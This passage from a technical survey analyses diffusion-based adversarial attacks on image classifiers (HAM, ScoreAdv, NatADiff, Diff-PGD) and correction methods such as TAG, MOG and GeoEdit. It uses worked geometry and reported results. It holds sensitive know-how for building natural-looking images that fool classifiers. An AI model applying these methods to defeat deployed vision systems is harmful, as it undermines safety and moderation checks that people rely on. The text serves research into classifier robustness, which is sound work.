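Taking the sign gives every entry of the latent the same size of change, but it also alters the direction that the projection has just corrected. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. A made-up example with three numbers shows the effect. Let the normal be $(3, 1, 1)$ and the gradient $(4, 0, -1)$. Both the dot product of the two and the squared length of the normal are 11, so the projection subtracts the normal exactly once:

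$$(4,0,-1) - \tfrac{11}{11}(3,1,1) = (1,-1,-2)$$

This is perpendicular to the normal, since $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$. Its sign is $(1, -1, -1)$, whose dot product with the normal is 1. The angle out of the tangent plane is

$$\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 10^\circ$$

The projection still helps here. The original gradient points 54° out of the plane, and its sign, without any projection, points 25° out.

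With 16,384 numbers, the error is probably much smaller. If the entries of the projected gradient and the predicted noise resemble unrelated draws from normal distributions, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The push is then typically about 0.3° out of the tangent plane, and a push of length 4.48 moves the latent outward by only about 0.02. Real gradients have more structure than random numbers, so the true angle could be larger. HAM could remove the error by projecting again after taking the sign, which would need only one more dot product.

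Taking the sign has a larger effect within the tangent plane. If the projected gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, it turns the push about 37° away from that gradient. The new direction depends on the latent's coordinate axes, not on the shape of the manifold. Even if the gradient pointed exactly along the clean manifold, the push would have a component perpendicular to the gradient, 60% as long as the push itself and mostly pointing off the clean manifold. The harm depends on how noisy the latent is.

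### One normal direction or thousands

In three dimensions, the clean manifold can be pictured as a straight wire and the noisy one as the surface of a hose around it. Each point on the hose has one direction perpendicular to the surface, while each point on the wire has two independent directions perpendicular to it. In general, the noisy shell has $n-1$ dimensions and one normal direction at each point, while a clean manifold of dimension $l$ has $n-l$ normal directions. If Stable Diffusion's clean latents formed a manifold of 1,000 dimensions, a number chosen for illustration, there would be 15,384 normal directions at each point, and HAM's projection would remove one of them.

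For a noisy latent, it can be enough to restrict each perturbation to directions around the shell that noisy latents form about the image manifold. Such a perturbation keeps the latent at the same distance from the manifold and doesn't change the nearest point on it. It changes the noise in the latent but not the picture underneath, and a good denoiser removes it. This is only safe while the new pattern still looks like noise, which it may not after many perturbations in similar directions.

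Near the end of denoising, noisy images lie close to the manifold. A push in any of the $n-l$ normal directions now shows up in the finished image, because few steps remain to remove it. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that at low noise the score, which is the predicted noise reversed and rescaled, points towards the manifold. Each score vector therefore gives one normal direction. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) recovers the rest by adding small amounts of noise to one clean point many times, collecting the score vectors, and applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each noise prediction gives one score vector, so finding all the normal directions takes at least $n-l$ predictions.

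HAM's projection is therefore best justified for the first perturbations, when the latent is noisiest. At the last perturbation, the projection allows movement in almost all the directions that lead off the clean manifold.

### Whether HAM's gradient needs projecting

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that seems to make the projection unnecessary. According to their Theorem 1, the gradient that comes back through the denoising steps is already almost tangent to the noisy manifold:

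$$\|\text{normal part of } \nabla_{z_t}L\| \ll \|\text{tangent part of } \nabla_{z_t}L\|$$

In the flat geometry of Chung and colleagues, a perfect denoiser removes any perturbation perpendicular to the clean manifold. Such a perturbation can't change the classifier's loss, so the gradient has no component in any perpendicular direction. The predicted noise is one of these directions, so subtracting the gradient's component along it would leave the gradient unchanged.

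Even with momentum, the projection matters only if the manifold is curved or the denoiser is imperfect, and in either case the simple argument for the theorem no longer holds exactly. Momentum means that $g_t$ includes gradients from earlier latents. Wang and colleagues add a corollary that the tangent space changes from step to step, so a direction that was tangent earlier may no longer be. But on a flat manifold the tangent directions are the same everywhere, so the old gradients would still need no correction.

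The ablation adds momentum and projection together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The pair clearly improved transfer to other classifiers, and Wang and colleagues credit both. But ACA and VENOM use momentum without this projection, so momentum alone could account for the gain. Testing that would require running HAM with momentum but no projection.

Even a perfect denoiser doesn't filter equally well at every timestep if the manifold has some thickness. As a simple model, suppose that clean latents vary in some direction with standard deviation $s$, following a normal distribution. Running deterministic denoising to the end in very small steps then multiplies a change in that direction by

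$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

For a main direction of variation with $s = 1$, this factor is 1 at every timestep. For a thin direction with $s = 0.1$, it is about 0.13 at HAM's first push and 0.5 at the last, on the same noise schedule as before. The gradient is scaled by the same factors. Theorem 1 therefore describes the early pushes much better than the late ones, when a single normal direction also covers the least.

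Evidence from real classifiers shows how much filtering the gradient needs. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied a privacy attack that reconstructs a typical face of a person from a classifier trained to recognise that person. The attacker searches the latent space of an image generator for a face that the classifier assigns to the chosen person. To measure how much of a classifier's gradient $g$ points along the image manifold, they computed an alignment score:

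$$\frac{\|P g\|}{\|g\|}$$

where $P$ projects onto the tangent space of a generator or decoder. A score of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space. A random vector in $d$ dimensions scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$ if the tangent space has $k$ dimensions.

With the tangent space estimated from Stable Diffusion's decoder, two face classifiers with ordinary training scored about 0.15 and 0.18, so only 2–3% of the gradient's squared length lay in the tangent space. A random vector would score about $\sqrt{1/48} \approx 0.14$, because the decoder turns each latent number into 48 pixel values. The scores stayed low throughout the reconstruction, while the classifier's confidence in the chosen person rose.

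This result is compatible with Theorem 1, because Peng and colleagues measured the gradient at the pixels, before it passes back through the generator. They show that backpropagation then discards the off-manifold part, as $J^\top$ does for a denoised estimate. This filtering isn't an exact projection, because it also stretches some tangent directions more than others. Their measurements explain why filtering matters and why attacks that add raw pixel gradients, such as AdvDiffuser, depend on later denoising to remove the off-manifold part.

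Backpropagating through Stable Diffusion's decoder alone doesn't make a latent gradient tangent to the manifold of natural latents, because the decoder accepts any 16,384 numbers, including those that don't form a natural latent. HAM also needs the denoising steps to remove the rest of the gradient's off-manifold component, and those steps use a trained network that is only an imperfect projection.

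Work on image restoration gives reason to doubt that they are close enough. *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* (2026) reports that guidance gradients often contain components perpendicular to the tangent space, and attributes artefacts that accumulate during sampling to these components. *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) notes that a series of later methods for staying on the manifold inherited Chung and colleagues' assumption that it is locally flat. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) states that standard restoration methods generally do not guarantee that samples stay on the manifold.

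The most useful measurement for HAM would be the angle between its gradient and the predicted noise. Wang and colleagues mention comparing these directions, but the main paper reports no values. In the 16,384-dimensional example, the cosine of that angle would have to be about 0.16 for a push of 4.48 to move the latent one standard deviation outward. For a random direction, the cosine is typically about 0.008. If HAM's gradients are nearly random relative to the predicted noise, removing one component changes almost nothing.

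Peng and colleagues also improved the gradient's direction without estimating a normal, by averaging the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and slightly rotated copies of the image. Components specific to one copy tended to cancel. For a ResNet-18 trained on one set of faces, this raised the success rate of the reconstructions from 81.5% to 93.8%. Averaging requires many more classifier gradients, and the whole attack took 1.6 times as long.

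### Damping the off-manifold part

Removing the entire normal component may also be too strict. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, reduce it instead. Their method, MOG, corrects classifier-free guidance, but the same algebra works for an adversarial gradient. They choose the update $u$ by weighing its cost against its benefit:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\,u^\top M u - \beta\,g^\top u$$

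Here $g$ is the direction that improves the objective fastest and $\beta$ sets the strength. The matrix $M$, called a metric, sets the cost of moving in each direction. With $M$ equal to the identity, all directions cost the same and the solution is simply $\beta g$. Jia and colleagues make one direction more expensive:

$$M = I + (\rho - 1)\,n n^\top$$

where $n$ is a vector of length 1 along the unprompted score, which is the same line as HAM's normal. They set the ratio $\rho$ to 10, so moving along $n$ costs ten times as much as moving at right angles to it. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = \beta M^{-1} g$, with

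$$M^{-1}g = g - \Big(1-\frac1\rho\Big)(n\cdot g)\,n$$

The update keeps $1/\rho$ of the normal component, which is 10% at the paper's setting of $\rho = 10$. As $\rho$ goes to infinity, the update becomes HAM's projection, which keeps none of the normal component.

Full projection slows progress because it removes the normal component, which also helps improve the objective. In the three-number example, a small step along the full gradient $(4,0,-1)$ raises the loss in proportion to $g \cdot g = 17$, compared with 6 for the projected gradient and 7.1 for MOG's update, $(1.3, -0.9, -1.9)$. Jia and colleagues illustrate the same effect with data along a spiral. Ordinary guidance cuts across the gap between the arms. Fully projected updates and MOG both stay near the spiral, but MOG approaches the target faster.

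They tested different ratios on Stable Diffusion XL with a high guidance scale of 15. A higher CLIP score in the table means that an image matches its prompt better.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Normal component kept | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 26.20 | 33.70 |
| 5 | 20% | 25.85 | 34.30 |
| 10 | 10% | 25.75 | 34.35 |
| 20 | 5% | 25.80 | 34.15 |
| 50 | 2% | 26.50 | 32.10 |

The drop at 50 is weaker evidence against full projection than it looks, because the main comparison includes APG, a rival method that removes the normal component completely, according to the paper's own analysis. On the same model and guidance scale, APG had a CLIP score of 33.78, compared with 34.05 for the basic version of MOG and 33.62 for ordinary guidance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, APG scored higher than MOG, 31.12 to 30.78, though its FID was slightly worse. If removing the last 2% of the normal component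 were as harmful as the drop suggests, APG should have done much worse. Damping is plausibly better than deletion, but these results suggest only a small advantage.

HAM's rule would produce the same push from MOG's update $(1.3, -0.9, -1.9)$ as from the fully projected gradient $(1, -1, -2)$, because their entries have the same signs. Damping would matter only for entries close enough to zero to change sign.

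Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their metric assumes a single off-manifold direction, which they consider sufficient for natural images but perhaps not for video. They also warn that the metric can be wrong where the diffusion model estimates the score poorly. An attack can push a latent into such regions, and once the latent has drifted far enough to make the noise prediction inaccurate, the normal that HAM and MOG derive from that prediction is unreliable too.

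### Estimating the tangent space from samples

GeoEdit, the image-editing method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't use a normal direction at all. It estimates the tangent directions from examples of nearby images, in five stages:

1. Add small random perturbations to the starting noise and denoise each copy. This gives a group of images close to the original.
2. Subtract the original image from each copy. The differences point roughly along the manifold, because a good diffusion model places all the copies near it.
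3. Apply PCA to the differences and keep the $k$ strongest directions as the columns of a matrix $U$.
4. Project the gradient $g$ of the editing objective onto these directions, $v = UU^\top g$, and take a small step along $v$.
5. Add a little noise and denoise for five short steps to undo any remaining departure from the manifold. Then repeat from stage 4, moving the copies along with the image and updating $U$ from time to time.

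Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated directions. With the constants gathered into $A$, $B$ and $C$, it has the form

$$\sin\theta \le A\rho + B\kappa\sigma + C\sigma^2$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle between an estimated direction and the true tangent space, $\rho$ is now the radius of the tube around the manifold, $\kappa$ measures curvature and $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbations. Smaller perturbations reduce the last two terms, since a curved surface looks flatter up close. They don't reduce the first, which comes from images lying near the manifold instead of exactly on it.

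Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "an old male" to guide changes to a face, with and without the projection. With the projection, the face aged visibly. Without it, most of each step pointed off the manifold and was removed by the denoising that followed, so the picture hardly changed. The comparison is visual and uses only one prompt, but it shows that a badly directed step achieves little even when denoising repairs the image. An attack made this way would produce a natural picture that the classifier still labels correctly.

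GeoEdit normally uses step sizes of 5 to 10. Even with the projection, its five denoising steps could no longer reliably return the image to the manifold when the step size exceeded about 90.

HAM removes only one direction out of 16,384 from the gradient, while GeoEdit, with ten copies, keeps at most nine. The bound guarantees that these few directions lie close to the tangent space, but not that they cover it. This suits an editor who wants smooth changes to pose or lighting, but an attacker needs a direction that fools the classifier, and there may be none among the nine. A random direction in Stable Diffusion's latent space would keep only about 2% of its length when projected onto nine directions.

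More copies would widen the choice of directions but take longer. Zhang and colleagues needed 8.4 seconds to build the first set of directions with 10 copies and 18.9 seconds with 20. Each edit then took 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. HAM currently uses 90 denoising steps. Rebuilding the set before every push by denoising ten perturbed copies to the end would add 780 steps, though these would not require backpropagation.

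*Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024) offers a compromise for image restoration called DiffStateGrad, which also projects the gradient onto a subspace that approximates the manifold but adapts the subspace's number of dimensions to the complexity of the gradient. The subspace is taken from the diffusion model and can introduce that model's biases into the result, so the paper advises against using the method for problems such as imaging black holes.

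## Correcting the latent after each perturbation

The noisy manifold is curved, so even a push in exactly the right direction ends slightly off it. Recalculating the direction before every push keeps this error small, but it doesn't remove the error left by earlier pushes.

HAM's direction rule misses some errors, which stay in the latent and affect every later noise prediction. This is a better reason to repair the latent than the one Wang and colleagues give. They conclude that the attack has to realign the latent continually because the tangent space changes from step to step. On its own, that change is mainly a reason to recalculate the direction, which HAM already does.

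### Matching the clean latent's statistics

A Stable Diffusion latent consists of four channels, each a 64 × 64 grid of numbers. After each push, and before the next denoising step, HAM shifts and rescales each channel so that its mean and standard deviation equal those of the clean photograph's latent $z^*_t$ at the same timestep:

$$\hat z_t \;\leftarrow\; \mu(z^*_t) + \sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}$$

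Here $\mu$ is a channel's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues adapted the formula from style transfer, where replacing these statistics gives one picture the style of another. HAM uses it to keep the statistics from changing. This adds almost no computation, because inversion has already produced the clean latents.

Suppose a clean channel has only three numbers, $(-1, 0, 1)$, and the attack has turned it into $(1, 3, -1)$. The perturbed channel has a mean of 1 and twice the clean standard deviation. Subtracting 1 gives $(0, 2, -2)$, and halving gives $(0, 1, -1)$. The mean and standard deviation now match the clean channel, but the numbers are in a different order. In a real latent, shuffling all 4,096 numbers in a channel would also leave both statistics unchanged but destroy the picture. Plausible statistics are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a latent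 to be natural.

Matching also fixes the latent's length, because each channel's mean and standard deviation determine that channel's length. In the earlier example of 12 sideways pushes in one fixed direction, suppose the pushes follow a pattern that averages to zero in each channel and is equally strong in all four. If matching resets the length after every push, the latent ends with a length of exactly 128 instead of 138.8. But matching removes only 6% of the pattern, leaving a component of about 51 along it, where random noise would typically have a component of about 1.

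The statistics also don't separate noise from picture. Suppose that late in denoising, the picture accounts for 0.97 of a channel's variance and noise for 0.03, and the attack adds 0.01 of noise. Matching divides both variances by 1.01, so the noise variance falls only from 0.04 to 0.0396, which is still 32% too high, and the picture fades slightly.

The correction is too strict in one respect. A slightly brighter version of a photograph is just as natural, but its latent may have different channel means, and matching those means to the original's would undo the brightening.

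For a typical push, the correction should be tiny. If the signs in HAM's first push were unrelated to the latent, the push would raise a latent standard deviation of 1 to about 1.0006, and matching would then change the latent by less than a fiftieth of the size of the push. Yet Wang and colleagues report that adding matching improved both attack success and image quality, though they show its separate effect only in a graph. The direction rule and matching together lowered FID from 62.9 to 61.9.

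If the gain is real, either HAM's pushes shift the channel statistics more than random pushes would, or something else shifts them. One candidate is the mismatch between HAM's inversion and its regeneration. Besides the rerouted attention layers, they differ in their solvers. Inversion uses a second-order solver to compute the clean latents, while regeneration uses plain DDIM steps to produce the image. Matching the channel statistics would correct part of the resulting difference, and running HAM with the pushes set to zero would show how much.

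### Blending in the photograph

ScoreAdv copies the photograph's content instead of its statistics. After each push, it adds noise to the reference photograph to suit the current timestep, then blends this noisy copy $x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$ into the perturbed sample $\tilde x_{t-1}$:

$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\,\tilde x_{t-1} + m\,x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$$

The mask $m$ sets how much the photograph contributes at each position. Huang and Tang compute it with ScoreCAM, which finds the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. ScoreCAM takes the activation maps from one of the classifier's layers and uses each to mask the photograph. It then adds up the maps, giving the most weight to those that leave the classifier most confident in the true label. The mask depends only on the photograph, its label and the classifier, so the attack needs to compute it only once.

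Repeated blending has a much stronger effect than a single blend. Where the mask is 0.01, a position loses half its own content in 69 steps, and ScoreAdv runs for 1,000 steps. This is only a rough guide, because the denoising network also moves information between positions. At the last step the copy contains no noise, so the finished image is a blend of the generated picture and the photograph itself.

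The blending ensures that the result resembles the photograph, but it also overwrites the adversarial perturbation, especially in the regions that support the true label. The attack therefore has to rely mostly on changes to the rest of the image. ObjectAdv instead attacks the object and copies the clean latent everywhere else.

Blending can also push a sample off its noisy manifold. The noise in the copy is independent of the noise in the sample, so averaging the two cancels some of it. The variance of the blended noise is

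$$\big[(1-m)^2 + m^2\big]\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})$$

With $m = 0.5$ this is half the correct variance, which leaves the sample well inside its shell. The fresh noise that ScoreAdv's sampler adds at every step restores some of the missing variance. A binary mask would avoid the problem, as would blending with a stored latent from inversion, as long as the attack started from the same inversion and the two latents still shared most of their noise.

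The choice of mask made a large difference in Huang and Tang's tests. FID was 44.9 with ScoreCAM, compared with 56.8 and 54.6 for two gradient-based masks, and ScoreCAM's images also fooled classifiers more often. Every version used blending, so the comparison shows where to blend but doesn't measure how much blending helps. Some error still accumulates despite blending. Applying adversarial perturbations at more steps made the attack succeed more often, but Huang and Tang warn that the accumulated noise can lower image quality.

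### Adding noise back and denoising again

NatADiff generates its images from random noise, so it has no photograph to copy. Collins and colleagues use time-travel sampling, which earlier researchers developed for tasks such as filling in missing parts of a picture. The attack takes a denoising step from $z_t$ to $z_{t-1}$, adds enough fresh noise to return to timestep $t$, and denoises again. The return step is

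$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;\epsilon$$

with a new random $\epsilon$ each time. Between timesteps 800 and 500, NatADiff denoises five times at each step before moving on, which means adding noise back four times.

Adding fresh noise dilutes an unnatural pattern that moment matching would leave in place. If the denoiser is perfect and the pattern is perpendicular to the clean manifold, denoising shrinks the pattern and the noise by the same factor, so the pattern's size in standard deviations of the noise stays the same. Adding noise back then multiplies that size by $q_{t-1}/q_t$, a factor below 1, where $q_t$ is again the ratio of noise to signal.

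With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule and NatADiff's 200 steps, at timestep 650 each return removes about 2% of the pattern, and four returns remove about 7%. From timestep 800 to 500, the returns together would leave about 1% of a pattern present at the start, so a component of 51 standard deviations would shrink to about half a standard deviation.

A real network removes less, and the attack keeps adding new perturbations. NatADiff applies its adversarial gradient on every pass from timestep 700 down to 0, so with time travel the attack perturbs the latent five times per step between 700 and 500 instead of once. Below 500, the attack continues, but time travel no longer corrects the perturbations, and they have fewer denoising steps left to smooth them out. HAM's whole attack takes place in this later part of denoising, from about timestep 400.

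Time travel also changes the image, because the model fills in different details each time it removes fresh noise. Liu and Wei found that purification also moved images away from the original photograph. This does little harm in NatADiff, which has no original to preserve, but in an attack on a particular photograph, the image could drift away from the original.

The returns add about 240 denoising steps to the original 200, and each step needs three noise predictions because NatADiff uses two prompts as well as an empty one. An image takes about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, more than HAM needs on an older card. Collins and colleagues say time travel improves image quality, and they show pictures of a tiger meant to be classified as toilet paper, made with and without it. A few pictures aren't enough to measure the improvement.

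### Estimating the timestep

Temporal Alignment Guidance (TAG), by Park and colleagues, corrects a sample according to how far its noise level seems to be from the right one. They train a small network, the time predictor, on noisy images to estimate which timestep each one comes from. During generation, TAG moves the sample in the direction that makes the correct timestep more probable:

$$x_t \;\leftarrow\; x_t + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(t\mid x_t)$$

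Here $p_\phi(t \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to timestep $t$, and $\omega$ is the strength of the correction.

Write $p_k(x)$ for the density of noisy images at timestep $k$, and $\gamma_k$ for its share of the total over all timesteps. If all timesteps are equally common in training, a perfect predictor gives timestep $k$ the probability $\gamma_k$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

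$$\nabla_x \log p(t\mid x) = \sum_{k\neq t}\gamma_k\,\big[\nabla_x\log p_t(x) - \nabla_x\log p_k(x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets pulls the sample towards the correct noisy manifold, and the second pushes it away from the others. If the sample resembles one from a noisier timestep, the correction makes it less noisy.

If the clean data were a single point, the correction would point directly towards or away from it, so it would repair an error in length but leave the pattern of 51 standard deviations in a latent of length 128 unchanged. With real images, the predictor can do more than match moments. It can learn to distinguish the grain of noise from image content, and so detect too much noise even when the total variance is right.

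The formula can also miss severe distortion because the probabilities always add up to 1. The best-fitting timestep therefore gets the highest probability even when none fits well. If a badly distorted image fits the correct timestep better than any other, $\gamma_t$ is close to 1 and the correction almost disappears.

To test TAG, Park and colleagues damaged the generation of CIFAR-10 images by adding random noise at each of 50 denoising steps. They calculated FID from 50,000 images. Without the added noise, FID was 11.8.

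| Standard deviation of added noise | FID without TAG | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 193.6 | 127.7 | 120.9 | 132.6 | 159.8 |
| 0.2 | 351.4 | 340.1 | 323.7 | 285.1 | 246.3 |
| 0.3 | 410.1 | 408.5 | 406.7 | 390.3 | 361.2 |

At the lowest noise level, TAG undid about 40% of the increase in FID. The damage was severe because the added noise stayed the same size while the image's expected noise shrank. HAM's perturbations, unlike this added noise, also shrink. But TAG is best suited to correcting random noise, which makes a sample too noisy for its timestep, whereas an adversarial perturbation can leave the noise level almost unchanged.

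With added noise of 0.1, raising the correction strength from 1 to 2 made FID worse, even though it reduced the average error in the predicted timesteps from 41.8 to 39.0. TAG follows a classifier's gradient, just as an attack does, so it may partly be fooling the time predictor instead of repairing the image. Training on noisy images should make the predictor harder to fool than an ordinary classifier, but not immune.

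A second test used a perturbation with a consistent direction, which is closer to an attack. The data formed two clusters in a plane, and each step shifted every sample by a fixed fraction of its position. The distance between the generated and true distributions was 6.46 without TAG and between 1.68 and 1.98 with it, depending on the predictor's size. However, the test had only two dimensions, which leaves few directions in which an error could go unnoticed.

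Park and colleagues also tested TAG on guided generation, where a classifier's gradient steers an unprompted diffusion model towards a chosen class. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, TAG lowered FID from 77.5 to 47.1 and raised the share of images classified as the chosen class from 54.3% to 84.4%. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, guided by a model that scores visual appeal instead of a classifier, TAG raised the average score from 7.95 to 9.09. The Stable Diffusion result shows that TAG can also work on latents, and in both tests TAG strengthened the guidance instead of cancelling it.

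TAG could not make up for excessive guidance. With a simpler guidance method on CIFAR-10, increasing the guidance strength fivefold raised FID from 217.1 to 384.8 without TAG and from 190.4 to 347.8 with it, so using the weaker guidance lowered FID far more than adding TAG did.

Two remedies for ordinary sampling errors did less well under this kind of guidance. Dividing each noise prediction by a constant gave an FID of 186.0, slightly better than TAG's, but lowered the share of images in the chosen class from 57.5% to 53.0%, while TAG raised it to 63.2%. Training the diffusion model with extra noise made FID clearly worse at two of the three noise levels tried and slightly better at the third. This supports the suspicion that tolerance for random errors doesn't carry over to errors introduced deliberately.

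TAG adds little computation to each step, since its gradient passes only through the small predictor. But training that predictor took one A100 GPU for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and it needs enough training to help. After 10,000 training steps, FID was 116.0, slightly worse than the 114.1 without TAG, and after 30,000 it was 102.7. Most of the predictors were accurate below timestep 600, a range that includes the timesteps HAM attacks.

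### Erasing the attack along with the error

A correction that works well in guided generation may not work as well in an attack. In guided generation, making a picture of a truck look more natural also makes it easier to classify as a truck, so the correction and the guidance help each other. An attacker wants a natural picture of a truck that the classifier labels as something else, so a correction that makes the picture more natural may also restore the correct label.

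A correction achieves nothing if it weakens the useful adversarial change and the drift equally. Suppose each push adds one unit of each, and the correction that follows halves both totals. After the 12th push, before its correction, there are about 2 units of each. The attacker could have got the same result with smaller pushes and no correction. If each correction instead keeps 90% of the useful change and 50% of the drift, the totals at the same point are about 7.2 and 2.0.

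Blending is the least selective of these methods because it overwrites both useful changes and drift wherever the mask value is high. Moment matching leaves the perturbation mostly intact, but it also leaves most kinds of drift uncorrected. Time travel works better in theory, because fresh noise weakens off-manifold patterns while changes to the image content can survive. In practice, it can also weaken the faint perturbations that many attacks depend on.

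An attacker can reduce the conflict by including the correction when computing the gradient. Xue and colleagues did this in 2023 with Diff-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent. In each round, Diff-PGD adds noise to the current image, denoises it with a diffusion model and gives the result to the classifier. It then passes the gradient back through the denoising steps to update the image. As in HAM and DiffAttack, this favours perturbations that survive denoising.

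Diff-PGD uses the diffusion model's learned distribution of natural images as its reference, and it limits the pixel changes to keep the result close to the photograph. Each round runs a short diffusion process and backpropagates through it, so Diff-PGD needs much more compute than ordinary PGD.

HAM's simulated runs include the remaining denoising steps but not the matching that follows the push, so each gradient ignores how matching will alter that push. The next gradient is computed from the corrected latent, so it can make up for what the matching undid. Including the matching in the simulation would be easy because its formula is simple to differentiate. NatADiff's returns are harder to include because each one adds different noise. The attack instead pushes again on each pass.

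Optimising through a correction also lets the attack exploit the denoising network's errors, so a perturbation may remain after the correction even though the image is no longer natural.

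## Reducing the conflict between fooling the classifier and keeping the image natural

Correcting the latent does not change the attack's objective. The attack still follows the gradient to raise the classifier's loss, and the correction then undoes some of the resulting drift off the natural image manifold. Other attacks change the objective, the gradient or the diffusion model itself so that each step causes less drift.

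Collins and colleagues tested how the strength of NatADiff's classifier gradient affects image quality, generating 50 images at each setting. Raising the strength from 20 to 200 increased the share of images that fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, from 38% to 96%, but it also worsened image quality, raising FID from 233.5 to 319.0. Calculating FID from only 50 images inflates it, so only the difference between the settings means much.

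### Aiming for features of both classes

Collins and colleagues think that following a plain classifier gradient tends to produce an imperceptible perturbation, or an image off the manifold if no suitable natural image is near. They designed NatADiff to steer toward images that belong to the true class but share features with the wrong one. Photographs in ImageNet-A often have this property. In one, ResNet-50's gradient concentrated on a school bus and the snowbanks beside the road, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate vehicles next to snowbanks with snowploughs.

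NatADiff steers towards such images with text. It divides classifier-free guidance between two prompts, one naming the true class $y$ and the other naming both $y$ and the wrong class $y_a$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[(1-\mu)\,v_y + \mu\,v_{y\cap y_a}\big], \qquad v_C = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

For a burger that the classifier should label as a banana, the second prompt is "banana and burger". The weight $\mu$ sets its share of the guidance. With $w = 7.5$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the values in the main experiments, the true class gets 6 units of guidance and the combination gets 1.5. (The general formula allows a different scale for each prompt.)

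NatADiff then changes the prediction to $\tilde\epsilon - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$, where $g$ is the classifier's gradient scaled to length 1 and the strength $s$ is 50 for ResNet-50. On Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the first push moves the latent by about 0.9, compared with 4.48 for HAM's first push, but NatADiff makes about 300 pushes. If the finished image doesn't fool the surrogate, the attack tries again with a larger $s$, up to five times in all.

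Collins and colleagues call this adversarial boundary guidance. The combined prompt can lead to a region where the diffusion model predicts noise accurately, because photographs containing both a burger and a banana exist. Without such photographs, the boundary could fall in a gap between clusters of images, where Yeats and colleagues found that networks predict noise least accurately.

Boundary guidance can also produce images that contain both objects. Raising its strength, $\mu$, from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate over nine classifiers, including the surrogate, from 52.1% to 69.5%. But at the higher settings, some images contained both objects and others showed only the wrong class. A classifier that names an object actually in the image has made no mistake, so part of the increase is spurious. Collins and colleagues chose $\mu = 0.2$ because they found no such images by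 eye at that setting. The average success rate there was 56.8%, 4.7 percentage points higher than without boundary guidance.

In plots of the features that ResNet-50 computes just before its final layer, NatADiff's images fell between the true and wrong classes. This is weak support for boundary guidance, because the attack had used the same network's gradient to push the images towards the wrong class. To isolate the effect of boundary guidance, the plots would need to include images from an attack without the combined prompt.

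### Averaging the gradient over altered copies

NatADiff also makes imperceptible perturbations less rewarding. It decodes the denoised estimate, alters it in $K$ different ways, averages the classifier's raw scores $h$ over the altered copies and takes one gradient:

$$g \propto \nabla_{z_t} \log p_{y_a}\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} h\big(\mathcal{T}_i(\mathcal{D}(\hat z_0))\big)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_i$ is one of the alterations, and $p_{y_a}$ converts the averaged scores into a probability for the wrong label. Suppose a faint pattern raises the wrong label's score by 10 but remains in only one of ten altered copies, while a visible banana-like texture raises it by 3 in every copy. The pattern then adds 1 to the average and the texture adds 3, so the gradient pushes the image more towards the texture.

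The technique comes from work on guiding diffusion models with ordinary classifiers. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) randomly shifts, resizes and recolours copies of the image, blanks out patches of them, and averages the classifier's loss over the copies. The paper proves that averaging a bounded loss over random noise limits how sharply the averaged loss can change. For Gaussian noise, this limit is inversely proportional to the noise's standard deviation, so noise wider than a small region of adversarial images smooths out the loss there. The proof covers added noise, not crops or colour changes, but averaging also reduced the problem in a test with ten transformations on ResNet-50.

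When Collins and colleagues removed the averaging from NatADiff, success against the surrogate rose slightly, from 96.9% to 98.7%, but mean success across all nine classifiers fell from 56.8% to 48.7%. Averaging therefore contributed more than boundary guidance did at the chosen setting. It also made the images worse, raising the FID from 56.7 to 66.5. Because averaging rules out faint perturbations, the attack has to make visible changes, which leave more room for artefacts.

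### Choosing a similar wrong class

When the attack can aim for any wrong label, NatADiff targets the class whose name is most similar to the true one, because a burger with some features of a sandwich is easier to draw than one with some features of a fire engine. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which converts each class name into a list of numbers. NatADiff then picks the class whose list is at the smallest angle to the true class's list. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, similar target classes gave better images and higher average attack success than random ones.

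Targeting random wrong classes caused the most trouble with ViT-H, a large transformer classifier. Collins and colleagues suggest that ViT-H separates unrelated classes too well for the diffusion model to find a plausible image between them. The attack instead produced visible artefacts, which they think inflated its success rate.

Confusing two similar dog breeds is a less serious error than confusing a dog with a fire engine, and it is harder to verify. NatADiff generates its image from noise, so if the prompt asks for a beagle and the diffusion model draws a dog that looks more like a foxhound, the classifier may be correct to label it a foxhound. Hu and colleagues applied a stricter test to InSUR, in which the wrong label must fall outside a broader category. That test would exclude many of these cases.

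### Fitting the model to the photograph first

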